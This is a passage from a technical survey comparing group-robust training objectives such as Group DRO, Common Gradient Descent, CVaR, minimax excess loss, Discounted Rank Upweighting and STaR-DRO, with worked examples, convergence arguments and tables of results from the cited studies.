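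The alternative that Piratla and colleagues propose, *Common Gradient Descent*, favours groups whose training also helps the others. Let $v_i$ be the gradient of group $i$'s loss. At each step the rule multiplies the group's weight by

$$\exp\Big(\eta \sum_j \sqrt{L_i L_j}\,\cos(v_i, v_j)\Big),$$

where $\eta$ is a step size, and then rescales the weights to sum to one. The cosine is positive when a small step that helps group $i$ also helps group $j$, and negative when it hurts. If the groups do not affect each other, only the term $L_i$ remains, and the rule becomes Group DRO's. Worst-group accuracy rose to 88.9% on Waterbirds and 90.0% on CelebA, and on MultiNLI and toxic comments it was within a point of Group DRO's. The convergence proof, however, is for the plain mean over groups. A group whose needs conflict with everyone else's gets little weight, and nothing in the proof protects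 it.

Both comparisons date from 2021 and used networks that are small by current standards. A 2026 reproducibility study by Delzer and Bender tested image classifiers with very little data and a very strong misleading cue. It compared Group DRO and Deep Feature Reweighting, which retrains only a network's last layer on a small balanced set, with methods that use explanations of a model's predictions to correct the model. The explanation-based methods generally did better, and the most consistent was Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation, which adds altered versions of training examples to break the link between the cue and the label. Group DRO was at some disadvantage because the study applied it to a model that had already learned the cue, instead of training with Group DRO from the start. Still, when a group has only a few examples, creating more of them may help more than any choice of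 weights.

### Many small groups

Having many small groups also makes the hard objective difficult to train. If each of 1,252 reviewers is a group, a batch of 64 examples can include at most 64 of them and will usually miss the worst one. *Bridging Jensen Gap for Max-Min Group Fairness Optimization in Recommendation* shows that worst-group training on small batches ends up away from the true optimum, and farther away with smaller batches.

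Acharya, Wardrope and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Minimax Group Fairness in Sequential Recommendation*, offer a comparison of few groups with many. Their model predicts which item a shopper will view next, using data on 22,178 users of an online shop. Group DRO had three equally represented groups, defined by how popular the items in a user's history were. The alternative was a CVaR objective that averages the loss over the worst fraction of users in each batch, as if each user were a group of one. The score is a scaled form of DCG, which is higher when the right item is nearer the top of 20 recommendations:

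| Training | Niche users | Mixed users | Popular-item users | All users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.214 | 0.210 | 0.240 | 0.225 |
| Group DRO | 0.215 | 0.213 | 0.248 | 0.230 |
| CVaR over users | 0.225 | 0.228 | 0.256 | 0.239 |

CVaR did best for every group and overall. That makes it a good training rule for this task, but the table shows no trade between weak and strong groups, and Acharya and colleagues chose the settings by overall score. (The objection of Hu and colleagues to reweighting single examples concerned classification error, so it does not conflict with a gain in ranking.)

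In a second experiment, niche users scored higher when Group DRO used groups defined by the length of a user's history (0.2242) than when it used popularity groups (0.2163), even though one of the popularity groups consists of niche users. How the groups are defined can therefore matter more than the number of weak groups the objective counts.

Having many groups is less of a problem for the hard objective if only a few are ever close to being the worst. Nguyen, Mehta and Guzmán formalize this in *Beyond Minimax Rates in Group Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025). They call a problem *$(\lambda, \beta)$-sparse* if, for every model, there is a set of at most $\beta$ groups whose losses are all at least $\lambda$ above those of the remaining groups. For example, if the losses are 0.90, 0.85, 0.30 and 0.25, the first two groups form such a set with $\lambda = 0.55$. The set may differ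 between models.

Their algorithm first draws a reference sample from every group. At each training step, it uses these samples to sort the groups by loss, looks for the first large gap, and draws new examples only from the groups above it. The groups below the gap cannot be the worst, so the adversary gives up nothing by ignoring them. For convex losses between 0 and 1, the number of draws needed to come within $\epsilon$ of the best worst-group loss is of the order of

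$$\frac{mn}{\lambda^2} + \frac{G^2D^2 + \beta}{\epsilon^2},$$

leaving out constants and logarithms, where $n$ is the number of model parameters and $G$ and $D$ are as before. Without sparsity, $m$ takes the place of $\beta$ in the second term and the first term disappears. As $\epsilon$ shrinks, the second term dominates, and with 1,000 groups and $\beta = 2$ its dependence on the number of groups falls by a factor of 500. The total number of groups remains in the first term, which does not grow with the accuracy demanded. That term has a large constant in the proof, 38,400 before a logarithm, so the saving may appear only at very small errors.

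Nguyen and colleagues tested a variant that needs less computation and searches for $\lambda$ during training. On census data with ten groups, it came within 0.00004 of the best worst-group loss in fewer than 400,000 draws. The method of Zhang and colleagues had difficulty getting that close even after nearly a million. Nguyen and colleagues' variant relied on a small gap, with $\lambda$ ending at 1/512. More than 60% of its draws came from one group of 186 people, out of 48,842 in the data, so it used each person's record more than a thousand times on average. The experiment shows faster optimisation on fixed data, but not how well the model would do for new members of that group.

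The target is still the loss of the single worst group, so $\beta$ is not a recommended value for $k$. If a thousand users' losses are spread out without a clear gap, $\beta$ is close to $m$, and working with $\beta$ instead of $m$ brings no benefit.

### Noisy labels and unavoidable error

When some groups are harder to predict than others, the hard objective can do badly even with few groups and plenty of data. Piratla and colleagues trained a linear classifier on groups of 450, 450 and 100 examples after flipping 20% of the labels in one of the large groups. The classifier could not fit the flipped labels, so that group always had the highest loss, and Group DRO trained on it alone. On clean test data, the worst group's loss was 0.35 with Group DRO and 0.25 with Common Gradient Descent. In a similar test on handwritten digits with a larger network, worst-group accuracy was 85.9% with Group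 DRO and 88.8% with Common Gradient Descent.

Capping the weights would limit this effect but not remove it, since a top-2 average over the three groups would still give the noisy group half the weight.

Training on excess loss deals with the cause. Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, propose the objective

$$\min_\theta \max_g \left[ L_g(\theta) - L_g^* \right],$$

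where $L_g^*$ is the lowest loss that any available model achieves on group $g$. In the ten-group example, if each of the other nine groups could reach 0.1, the worst excess is 0.7 for model C and 0.1 for D and E.

Their illustration also uses a fair coin, along with a second group whose outcome is always 0.1. The model must predict either 0.3 for both groups or 0.6 for both. The hard objective selects 0.6, which, compared with 0.3, lowers the squared error on the coin by 0.03 but raises it on the predictable group by 0.21. The excess-loss objective selects 0.3.

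Agarwal and Zhang also give a case where the raw loss leads to the better choice. With 0.01 for the small quantity in their example, the losses are:

| Model | Group 1 | Group 2 | Worst loss | Worst excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| G | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| H | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

The excess-loss objective selects G, even though H is much better for group 2 and only 0.01 worse for group 1. This happens because group 1's baseline of zero comes from F, which fails group 2 completely. Excess loss therefore works better when groups differ in noise than when their best models conflict.

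In practice, $L_g^*$ is usually unknown. *Efficient Stochastic Approximation of Minimax Excess Risk Optimization* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2023) estimates it for convex problems and shows that the estimation errors stay under control. Konti and colleagues train separate models on each group's own data and measure their loss on held-out patients. They use a second round of cross-validation to choose the type of model, because choosing and evaluating on the same patients would make the estimate too low. They then subtract a margin for sampling error, because an overestimate would hide a group's excess loss and reduce its weight. An equal error in every group leaves the order of the groups unchanged, so it does no harm.

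Their results from November 2026 show how much the method depends on these estimates. On simulated patients, where the true optimum was known, training on excess loss reduced the worst group's excess from 0.508 under Group DRO to 0.387. On heart-disease data from four hospitals, it raised the excess from 0.197 to 0.276. One of the hospitals had only 123 patients, and the margin cut its estimate from 0.238 to 0.076. However, the excess score is calculated from these doubtful estimates, and excess-loss training had the lower raw worst-group loss, at 0.558 compared with 0.589 for Group DRO. On two other medical datasets with their original groups, the two methods performed almost equally. Konti and colleagues conclude that the correction helps when it changes which group is worst and the estimates are reliable.

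The two remedies can also be combined. *Equity by Design?* (2026) uses CVaR over groups of consumers and measures each consumer's loss against the best list of recommendations that person could receive. The system can compute this baseline directly from its relevance scores, which avoids the estimation problem.

### A duty to protect every group

A law or a promise to users may require acceptable results for every group. In that case, a softened objective alone is a poor safeguard, because gains for the next-worst groups can offset a very bad result for the worst one. The hard objective addresses the requirement directly, at least if the worst group can improve.

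However, the hard objective may not fulfil a duty to treat groups equally. Accuracies of 80% and 95% have a higher minimum than 78% and 80%, but a much wider gap. In *Re-weighting Based Group Fairness Regularization via Classwise Robust Optimization* (2023), Group DRO substantially improved worst-group accuracy over ERM but left the largest disparity between groups of all the robust variants tested. The hard objective can also neglect groups other than the worst, as when it scores models C and D equally.

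A limit on each group's loss is often a more practical way to express the duty. The developer can train with several values of $k$, discard every model that exceeds the limit for any group, and choose among the rest by a softer score. This needs enough validation data to measure each group's loss reliably. With a limit of 0.6, model D would still fail because of its unlearnable group. No choice of weights could change that, but better information about the group might. Konti and colleagues prove that recording more tests for the same patients cannot raise the lowest attainable loss if the model can ignore them, and informative tests can lower it.

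## Weighting groups by accuracy rank, compared with Group DRO

Discounted Rank Upweighting (DRU) sets the group weights once per *epoch* (one pass through the training data), using only the order of the groups' accuracies. Group DRO adjusts its weights after every batch, using the size of the losses.

### The DRU rule

Liu and colleagues modelled DRU on Just Train Twice, a method that trains one model, finds the training examples it gets wrong, and trains a second model with extra weight on those examples. DRU repeats the reweighting within a single training run and, unlike Just Train Twice, uses group labels. The procedure is:

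1. Train for one epoch with all weights equal to 1, as in ERM.
2. Rank the groups by training accuracy, starting with rank 0 for the least accurate.
3. Compute each group's weight from its rank.
4. Train for another epoch with these weights, then go back to step 2.

The weight of a group with rank $r_g$ is

$$w_g = \begin{cases} \dfrac{\log_2(C+2)}{\log_2(r_g+2)} & \text{if } r_g \le C,\\[2ex] 1 & \text{if } r_g > C.\end{cases}$$

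The number $C$ is the cutoff. Liu and colleagues tried values of 10, 20, 50 and 100, which give these weights:

| Rank | $C=10$ | $C=20$ | $C=50$ | $C=100$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.58 | 4.46 | 5.70 | 6.67 |
| 1 | 2.26 | 2.81 | 3.60 | 4.21 |
| 2 | 1.79 | 2.23 | 2.85 | 3.34 |
| 5 | 1.28 | 1.59 | 2.03 | 2.38 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 1.24 | 1.59 | 1.86 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.28 | 1.50 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

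A larger cutoff upweights more groups and multiplies the weights of those already upweighted by a common factor. The ratios among those groups stay the same, so the group at rank 0 always has 1.58 times the weight of the group at rank 1. On a dataset with only four groups, all the cutoffs in the table therefore give the same relative weights, and tuning $C$ would change only the overall scale of the loss.

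The rule has four variants because it leaves two choices open. One is the rank, which can be a group's place in the list (Liu and colleagues call this gDRU) or its percentile (qDRU). With 1,252 reviewers and $C=10$, ranking by place applies the formula to 11 groups, the last of which gets a weight of exactly 1. Ranking by percentile applies it to roughly the weakest tenth, about 125 groups, and the weakest dozen or so all get weights between 2.26 and 3.58. Liu and colleagues prefer percentiles when there are many groups, since the logarithm flattens out quickly.

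The other choice is whether to upweight all of a group's examples (+G) or only those the model misclassified in the previous epoch (+M). Under +M, a group with accuracy $a$ has an average weight of $1 + (1-a)(w_g-1)$. For $w_g = 3.58$, this is 2.55 at 40% accuracy and 1.52 at 80%. +M therefore restores some of the dependence on how low a group's accuracy is, which ranking removes. The drawback is that the misclassified examples are likely to include mislabelled ones and fake reviews. Liu and colleagues suggest that +G may be more resilient to such noise. In their tests on unseen reviewers, the best variant depended on the dataset and the score.

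### How far DRU moves from ordinary training

The weight of 6.67 applies to only one group among many. The following table gives the share of the total weight that goes to the weakest tenth of 1,252 groups. These shares are calculated from the formula, assuming that the groups are the same size and that all their examples are upweighted.

| Cutoff | Ranked by place | Ranked by percentile |
|---|---|---|
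| 10 | 10.4% | 14.1% |
| 20 | 10.8% | 16.8% |
| 50 | 11.6% | 19.5% |
| 100 | 12.8% | 20.2% |

Equal weights would give the weakest tenth of groups 10% of the total weight, and a top-k average with $k = 125$ would give it 100%. At its most extreme setting, DRU gives the weakest tenth twice the share that equal weights would, and with $C=10$ by place it is nearly the same as ordinary training. The worst group never gets more than about 0.5%. With this many groups, DRU is much closer to averaging over all groups than to optimizing for the worst one.

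This is also true of "Worst", the baseline that Liu and colleagues use to represent the hard approach. It upweights only the previous epoch's worst group, by a constant factor of 2, 3 or 5. They describe it as DRU with a cutoff of zero, although the formula would then give every group a weight of 1, which is ERM. Even with a factor of 5, the worst of 1,252 equally sized groups gets only 0.4% of the weight, so training this way is a poor substitute for minimising the worst group's loss.

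DRU applies a group's weight to each of its examples, so the group's total influence is its weight times its number of examples. Reviewers in the Amazon training set have at least 75 reviews and 196 on average. A reviewer with 75 reviews and a weight of 2.26 has less total influence (170) than an average reviewer with a weight of 1 (196).

On Waterbirds the effect would be larger. If the 56 images of waterbirds on land were the least accurate group, DRU by place would raise their share of the weight from 1.2% to at most 2.7%, whatever the cutoff. Liu and colleagues did not train on Waterbirds, so this is an inference from the formula, but it suggests that DRU is unsuitable for a rare group unless one balances the groups first.

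### Group DRO's update

Group DRO starts from equal weights that sum to one. At each step, the algorithm of Sagawa and colleagues draws a group $g$ uniformly at random and then an example from that group. If the model's loss on the example is $\ell$, the algorithm makes the update

$$q_g \leftarrow q_g\, e^{\eta \ell}$$

and divides all the weights by their sum. It then takes a gradient step on the example, scaled by the new $q_g$. In practice it uses batches of examples and the average loss of each group in the batch. The step size $\eta$ controls how fast the weights move. Liu and colleagues set it to 0.01, as do Johnny, Guda and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair and Robust Volumetric CT Classification*, for lung scans from four hospitals.

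Group DRO deliberately updates its group weights gradually. Sagawa and colleagues found that the earlier algorithm of Oren and colleagues, which selected the worst groups afresh at each step, was unstable in some settings.

Because the update multiplies, its effects accumulate. Suppose groups $g$ and $h$ have each had $n$ updates, and let $\bar\ell_g$ and $\bar\ell_h$ be their average losses over those updates. Then

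$$\frac{q_g}{q_h} = e^{\eta n (\bar\ell_g - \bar\ell_h)}.$$

With $\eta = 0.01$ and a gap of 0.5 in average loss, the ratio of the two groups' weights is about 1.6 after 100 updates of both groups and 148 after 1,000. The weights are a softmax of each group's average loss so far, with a tilt of $\eta n$ after $n$ updates. The tilt is 10 after 1,000 updates and keeps rising as training continues.

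Group DRO therefore weights several groups during training, as Liu and colleagues concede, although its objective is the worst group's loss. They object that its exponential weights are a strong assumption that often leads to poor test results. But DRU's logarithmic discount is also an assumption, borrowed from the scoring of search results.

The ratio stops changing if the losses become equal, as they do at $\theta = 1/2$ in the earlier example with losses $\theta^2$ and $(1-\theta)^2$.

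On the Amazon data, a rough estimate from the formula suggests that Group DRO also stops well short of training on the worst reviewer alone, though it goes much further than DRU. Liu and colleagues train for at most five epochs in batches of 16, so each reviewer appears in about 195 batches per epoch if the sampler draws groups uniformly. If one reviewer's loss stayed 0.5 above that of all the others, that reviewer's weight would be 2.7 times any other's after one epoch and about 130 times after five, or about 9% of the total weight. Real gaps change during training, so these figures are only approximate.

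The sampling matters because a group gains weight only when it appears in a batch. Johnny and colleagues note that a group missing from a batch counts as having zero loss, so its weight shrinks when the other groups' weights grow. A group with a loss of 0.9 that appears in every fourth batch therefore gains no more weight than a group with a loss of 0.225 that appears in every batch. Drawing the groups uniformly avoids this bias.

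Soma and colleagues draw groups in proportion to their weights and correct for this by using $e^{\eta \ell / q_g}$ as the multiplier. The correction changes the effect of the step size so much that a value that works with it can be useless without it, and vice versa. With 1,252 equal weights, $\eta = 0.01$ and a loss of 1, a single draw would multiply a group's weight by more than 270,000.

### The two rules on the same losses

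A made-up example shows the differences. Suppose reviewers P and Q are the two weakest of 1,252 at the start, and each group gets 200 Group DRO updates per epoch at $\eta = 0.01$. Suppose also that DRU ranks by place with $C = 10$, and that accuracy gives the same order as loss. The table shows how far P's and Q's average losses in each epoch are above a typical reviewer's, and their weights at the end of the epoch relative to that reviewer's.

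| Epoch | Loss gap, P | Loss gap, Q | Group DRO, P | Group DRO, Q | DRU, P | DRU, Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 3.3 | 3.0 | 3.58 | 2.26 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 9.0 | 7.4 | 3.58 | 2.26 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 10.0 | 18.2 | 1.00 | 3.58 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 11.0 | 40.4 | 1.00 | 3.58 |

(The same losses appear under both rules to make the weights comparable. In real training, different weights would lead to different losses.)

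DRU's weights stay within a fixed limit, whereas Group DRO's compound during training. A reviewer who remains weak keeps the weight of 3.58 under DRU however long training lasts, while Q's weight under Group DRO is still more than doubling each epoch at the end. Group DRO can be milder than DRU early in training, since with a gap of 0.5 it takes about 255 updates to reach a ratio of 3.58. Shortening training or lowering $\eta$ therefore also softens Group DRO, perhaps unintentionally.

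The first epoch shows that rank weights don't depend on the size of the gaps. P and Q have almost the same loss, and Group DRO gives them almost the same weight, but DRU does not. If Q's gap had been 0.10 instead of 0.55 and Q still ranked second, its DRU weight would stay at 2.26, while its Group DRO weight would fall from 3.0 to 1.2.

When P improves in the third epoch, it leaves DRU's upweighted list and loses 72% of its weight at once, because DRU uses only the latest ranking. Group DRO's weights reflect every loss since training began, so P keeps ten times the weight of a typical reviewer even though it is now almost typical. The better response depends on why P improved. If P improved because of the extra weight, removing that weight may cause P to fall back and return to the list an epoch later. If P only needed more training, as most groups do at first, Group DRO keeps extra weight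 on a group with little left to gain.

Group DRO's slowness can be a serious problem when the worse of two groups becomes the better one. Suppose one group is worse than another by 0.5 for 500 updates, and then the gap reverses. At that point the group that is now better has 12 times the other's weight, and the weights become equal only after another 500 updates. On the Amazon data, those 500 updates would take about two and a half epochs, half of a full training run. DRU would respond after the next ranking.

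A group near DRU's cutoff can enter or leave the list with little effect, since the weight is 1.04 at rank 9 and 1 at rank 10, but changes in rank near the top matter much more. Group DRO never drops a group, because multiplying a weight by an exponential cannot make it zero. Some recent methods change this update. For example, *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* smooths the losses over time, and *STaR-DRO* (Fodeh, Puthiaraju and colleagues, 2026) also allows weights of zero.

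### Why DRU may not settle

DRU resembles gradient descent on a rank-weighted objective, but differs in that its ranks can be up to an epoch old and are based on accuracies rather than losses.

DRU minimises a fixed weighted loss within each epoch, but that loss changes when a new ranking changes the weights. This can make training oscillate, as it does for the two groups with losses $\theta^2$ and $(1-\theta)^2$. Suppose the worse group has a weight of 3.58 and the other 2.26, and each epoch runs until the weighted loss reaches its minimum. If the first group starts out worse, the epoch ends at $\theta = 2.26/(3.58+2.26) = 0.39$. The second group is now worse, so the next epoch ends at 0.61, and later epochs keep alternating between these two values. The best model under these rank weights is at $\theta = 1/2$, where both losses are 0.25. No epoch ends there, and the worse group's loss is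 0.38 after every epoch.

This is an extreme case, because real epochs do not reach the minimum. If each epoch covered a tenth of the distance to it, $\theta$ would stay within about 0.01 of the best value. A small or shrinking learning rate therefore keeps $\theta$ closer to that value.

Ge and Jiang (2024), in *SOREL*, describe the same behaviour for rank weights on single examples. When the algorithm recomputes the weights by sorting, a small change in the model can produce a large change in the weights, and the parameters may oscillate near points where losses are tied. To reduce this, they penalize how far the weights move from one round to the next. In practice they update the weights once per pass through the data, as DRU does. They prove convergence for convex losses with a strongly convex penalty on the parameters. A similar penalty on weight changes might stabilize DRU.

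*Stochastic Optimization for Spectral Risk Measures* (Mehta, Roulet and colleagues, 2022) analyses a still closer relative, which holds rank weights fixed between periodic sorts. The proof applies to convex losses with a penalty on parameter size and a smoothed version of the ranking. Without smoothing, the method relies on the order of the losses settling as the model nears the optimum. On simulated data with 800 examples, the order settled for two sets of weights that change gradually from rank to rank, but it had not settled after 64 epochs for the superquantile, whose weights jump from zero to their full value.

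DRU's weights have no such jump at the cutoff, and a whole group's accuracy is probably steadier than the loss on one example. Both are reasons for some optimism. However, Mehta and colleagues also found that sorting once per pass worsened the bias on 20,000 wildlife photographs, so they sorted more often.

Sorting more often would not remove the problem with ranking by accuracy, which makes the rank-weighted loss discontinuous. Suppose the model classifies 60% of group A's examples correctly and 61% of group B's, but B has the higher loss, 1.5 compared with 1.0, because the model is more confident in its mistakes there. A has weight 3.58 and B has weight 2.26, so their weighted losses add up to about 7.0. If B's accuracy slips to 59%, the groups swap weights and the sum jumps to about 7.6, even if the losses have barely moved. A gradient step that lowers the weighted loss under the current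 ranking may therefore raise it under the next. With ranking by loss, two groups swap weights only when their losses are equal, so the sum cannot jump.

This argument is an inference from the rule. Liu and colleagues do not prove that DRU converges, which they list as a limitation. They report no convergence problems in practice, but in five epochs the ranking can change the weights at most four times, which leaves little opportunity to see a cycle. In a run that short, which groups happen to be on the list in the last epoch may matter more.

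Group DRO has a convergence proof, but it applies only to convex losses and to the average of the parameters over all steps. Neural networks have non-convex losses, and developers usually keep the parameters from one step. Sagawa and colleagues also give a non-convex example in which the best worst-case loss is 0.6, but minimising any fixed weighted average of the two losses gives a worst-case loss of 1.0. If DRU's ranking settles, DRU trains with fixed weights from then on and has the same limitation.

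DRU's training loss can rise between epochs just because the group weights have changed, so it is a poor guide to whether the model is improving. A score with a fixed definition, such as the average accuracy of the weakest tenth of validation groups, measures improvement more reliably.

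## How group weights go wrong in training

### Examples the model has memorised

Group DRO's failure on CelebA came with a network that fitted every training example, so Sagawa and colleagues made it harder for their models to do so. One way was a strong $\ell_2$ penalty, which adds a multiple of the sum of the squared parameters to the loss. They raised the multiple from the usual 0.0001 to 1.0 on Waterbirds and 0.1 on CelebA. On MultiNLI a stronger penalty did not help, but stopping early did. The worst group's accuracies, in per cent, were:

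| Dataset and setting | ERM, training | ERM, test | Group DRO, training | Group DRO, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, standard | 100.0 | 60.0 | 100.0 | 76.9 |
| Waterbirds, strong penalty | 35.7 | 21.3 | 97.5 | 84.6 |
| CelebA, standard | 99.9 | 41.1 | 100.0 | 41.1 |
| CelebA, strong penalty | 40.4 | 37.8 | 93.4 | 86.7 |
| MultiNLI, standard | 99.9 | 65.7 | 99.0 | 66.4 |
| MultiNLI, early stop | 78.6 | 66.0 | 83.3 | 77.7 |

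Under the standard settings, models on all three datasets reach near-perfect training accuracy but much lower test accuracy, which indicates memorisation.

The penalty alone does not fix the problem, and under ERM it lowered the worst group's test accuracy on Waterbirds from 60.0% to 21.3%. A model that cannot fit every example must make errors on some of them, and ERM leaves those errors in the small groups. Group DRO gives those errors more weight, but the weights can only affect which groups have errors when the model cannot fit every example.

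The Waterbirds result under the standard settings does not quite fit this account. Both models fitted the training images perfectly, yet Group DRO was still 16.9 points better on the worst test group. Sagawa and colleagues describe the two methods as similar without extra regularisation, which is true only of CelebA and MultiNLI. On Waterbirds the weights presumably influenced which solution the network reached before the losses vanished.

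Even with the strong penalty, the smallest Waterbirds group did 15.4 points worse on test images than in training, compared with 1.0 point for the largest group. Sagawa and colleagues therefore propose adding $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss before taking the maximum, where $n_g$ is the number of examples in the group and $C$ is a constant to tune. With $C = 1$, this adds 0.13 to the loss of the smallest group, which has 56 images, and 0.013 to the loss of a group a hundred times as large. The added term doesn't change the gradient of any group's loss, only how much weight the group receives.

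### Where reweighted training ends

A linear model with more parameters than examples shows how weights can stop mattering altogether. Let the prediction for example $i$ be $x_i \cdot \theta$, let the loss be half the squared error, and let $w_{i,t}$ be the example's weight at step $t$. Gradient descent makes the update

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \sum_i w_{i,t}\,(x_i \cdot \theta_t - y_i)\,x_i.$$

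Each training step adds multiples of the input vectors $x_i$ to the parameters. Suppose two runs start from the same parameters, use different weights and both reach zero training loss. The difference $d$ between their final parameters is then a sum of multiples of the $x_i$. Both trained models predict every label exactly, so $x_i \cdot d = 0$ for every $i$. Therefore $d \cdot d = 0$, so the two models are identical.

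For example, take the inputs (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1) with labels 1 and −1, and start from zero with a step size of 0.1. Equal weights of 1 give (0, 0.1, −0.1) after one step. Raising the second example's weight to 5 gives (−0.4, 0.1, −0.5), which is a very different model. If training continues, both runs end at (0, 1, −1).

The proof allows the weights to change during training, for example with ranks that change every epoch or with losses on held-out data. It does not cover an example whose weight is always zero, because that example's input never enters the sum and the model need not fit it. Discarding examples can therefore change the final model in cases where reweighting them cannot. Bi-level methods, which choose the weights so that the trained model does well on held-out data, can get around the result in this setting by dropping some examples or by stopping before the model fits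 the rest.

Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found a similar pattern in deep networks, even though these are not linear. Weights affected the networks early in training but had less and less effect in later epochs. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, proved that very wide networks, which behave almost like linear models during training, end up close to the ERM solution. The proof allows the weights to change but assumes that they eventually settle at positive values. DRU's weights are always positive but may never settle, so the theorem does not strictly cover it. Still, the linear case gives little reason to hope that continually changing the weights would help.

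All of this applies to training that continues until the loss vanishes, and five epochs on the Amazon reviews may stop well short of that. A more immediate problem for DRU is that it ranks groups by training accuracy. Once the model has memorised a group, that group's training accuracy is high, so it loses its extra weight even if the model still fails on new examples from it. Ranking by accuracy on held-out examples would avoid this, but those examples could then not be used for training or for an unbiased choice between models.

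### Weights that follow noise

Group DRO estimates each group's difficulty from the current batch. With nine groups and three examples per batch, at least six groups are missing from each batch, and the loss for a group that is present may come from a single example.

Fodeh and colleagues faced this problem when they fine-tuned language models to label messages between patients and clinicians. For each sentence, the model must name one or more kinds of communication, called *Codes*, such as giving information or sharing a decision. It must also give a finer *Sub-code* for each and quote the supporting words. The nine Codes are the groups. The training set had only 1,268 sentences, and each graphics processor processed three sentences at a time. The most common Code had 930 annotations and the rarest had 26.

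Their method, STaR-DRO, replaces Group DRO's update with the following steps:

1. Compute the average loss $\hat L_g$ of each group in the batch. If an example belongs to several groups, divide its contribution among them.
2. Smooth the losses over time with $L_g \leftarrow (1-\rho) L_g + \rho \hat L_g$. Groups missing from the batch keep their old value.
3. Divide each smoothed loss by the average for the groups in the batch. The result, $a_g$, is above 1 for a group that is harder than average. Set $a_g = 0$ for missing groups.
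4. Update the group weights:
$$q_g \leftarrow \left[\, q_g^{\alpha-1} + (\alpha-1)\,\eta\, a_g - \lambda \,\right]_+^{1/(\alpha-1)}.$$
Here $[\cdot]_+$ turns negative numbers into zero, and $\lambda$ is the number that makes the new weights sum to one.
5. Turn each weight into a multiplier $b_g = 1 + (U-1)\,h_g^{\gamma}$, where $h_g = \max\left(0, \frac{m q_g - 1}{m-1}\right)$ and $m$ is the number of groups. Missing groups get a multiplier of 1.
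6. Multiply each example's loss by its group's multiplier (or the average, if it has several groups), add up the results and divide by the sum of the multipliers.

The smoothing in step 2 reduces the noise. If the errors in successive batches are independent, smoothing reduces their standard deviation to 42% of its original size at $\rho = 0.3$, the starting value Fodeh and colleagues use, and to 12% at $\rho = 0.03$, their final value. But at $\rho = 0.03$, the average covers roughly the last 33 appearances of a group. For a Code with 26 annotations, that is more than an epoch, so the estimate partly describes an older and worse model. The rescaling in step 3 is meant to limit the influence of these old losses.

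Step 4 is called Tsallis mirror ascent, after a family of entropies. As $\alpha$ approaches 1, it becomes Group DRO's exponential update, which never sets a weight to zero. Larger values of $\alpha$ allow zeros. For example, suppose $\alpha = 2$, three groups have weights of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the update adds 0.3, 0.1 and 0. Subtracting $\lambda = 0.15$ from each sum and replacing the negative result with zero gives 0.65, 0.35 and 0. The exponential update would multiply the original weights by $e^{0.3}$, $e^{0.1}$ and 1, then rescale them to about 0.55, 0.36 and 0.08.

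In step 5, only weight above the uniform level $1/m$ has any effect. With nine groups, $U = 15$ and $\gamma = 0.75$, a group with a weight of 0.246 gets a multiplier of 4.4, and every group at or below 1/9 gets 1. A batch made up entirely of easier groups trains exactly as usual, but in a mixed batch the easier examples lose weight, because step 6 divides by the sum of the multipliers. In a batch of three examples with multipliers of 4.4, 1 and 1, the two easier examples get 16% of the weight each, instead of a third. The claim by Fodeh and colleagues that step 5 avoids reducing the weight of easier groups is therefore only partly true.

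Fodeh and colleagues compared ordinary fine-tuning, Group DRO and STaR-DRO on four Llama models. They measured performance by F1, which combines the share of predicted labels that are right with the share of true labels that the model finds. Both robust methods began reweighting in the second of three epochs, when the losses depend more on the groups and less on the model being untrained.

| Parameters | Code: ordinary | Code: Group DRO | Code: STaR-DRO | Sub-code: ordinary | Sub-code: Group DRO | Sub-code: STaR-DRO |
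|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 77.86 | 75.91 | 77.78 | 63.21 | 61.86 | 64.45 |
| 3 billion | 78.85 | 76.74 | 79.98 | 64.90 | 63.55 | 66.03 |
| 8 billion | 78.61 | 76.94 | 79.77 | 66.52 | 64.31 | 66.80 |
| 70 billion | 79.24 | 80.02 | 81.47 | 67.78 | 68.68 | 69.30 |

On the three smaller models, Group DRO lowered Code F1 by 1.91 points on average. STaR-DRO raised Sub-code F1 at all four sizes. Its Code F1 fell by 0.08 points on the smallest model, although Fodeh and colleagues report a rise at all four sizes.

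Noisy weights probably explain only part of Group DRO's poor scores. On the 3-billion-parameter model, Group DRO reduced the average validation loss over the nine Codes from 0.328 to 0.301, but Code F1 fell by 2.11 points. The loss it was minimising was a poor stand-in for Code F1, since the loss covers every piece of the output, including brackets and quotation marks, while Code F1 depends only on the labels.

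Fodeh and colleagues also removed parts of STaR-DRO one at a time on the same model. The F1 columns show the change from ordinary fine-tuning:

| Version | Code F1 | Sub-code F1 | Average group loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full STaR-DRO | +1.13 | +1.13 | 0.293 |
| Without the bounded multiplier | −0.55 | +0.14 | 0.310 |
| Without smoothing | +0.07 | +0.11 | 0.310 |
| Without rescaling | +0.27 | +1.03 | 0.319 |
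| Group DRO | −2.11 | −1.35 | 0.301 |

The bounded multiplier mattered most for Code F1, and removing the smoothing lowered each score by about a point. Rescaling had the largest effect on the group losses. The differences are only one or two points on one model, so the order of importance is uncertain. No version replaced the Tsallis update with the exponential one, so the experiment gives no evidence that sparse weights help. All nine groups kept some weight at the default settings anyway. At an extreme setting, a group's weight fell to zero and two groups held more than 94% of the total, which Fodeh and colleagues regard as a failure. They advise starting with small weight updates and using smaller ones when there are more groups.

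STaR-DRO also keeps Group DRO's bias against groups that are often missing from the batch, because step 3 gives a missing group a signal of zero. In the default run, the two most common Codes got the two largest weights, about 0.25 each. The common Codes also had higher losses than the rare ones after ordinary fine-tuning (0.358 compared with 0.313), so their weights may reflect difficulty as well as frequency. Anyone using the method to protect rare groups would need to check which is responsible.

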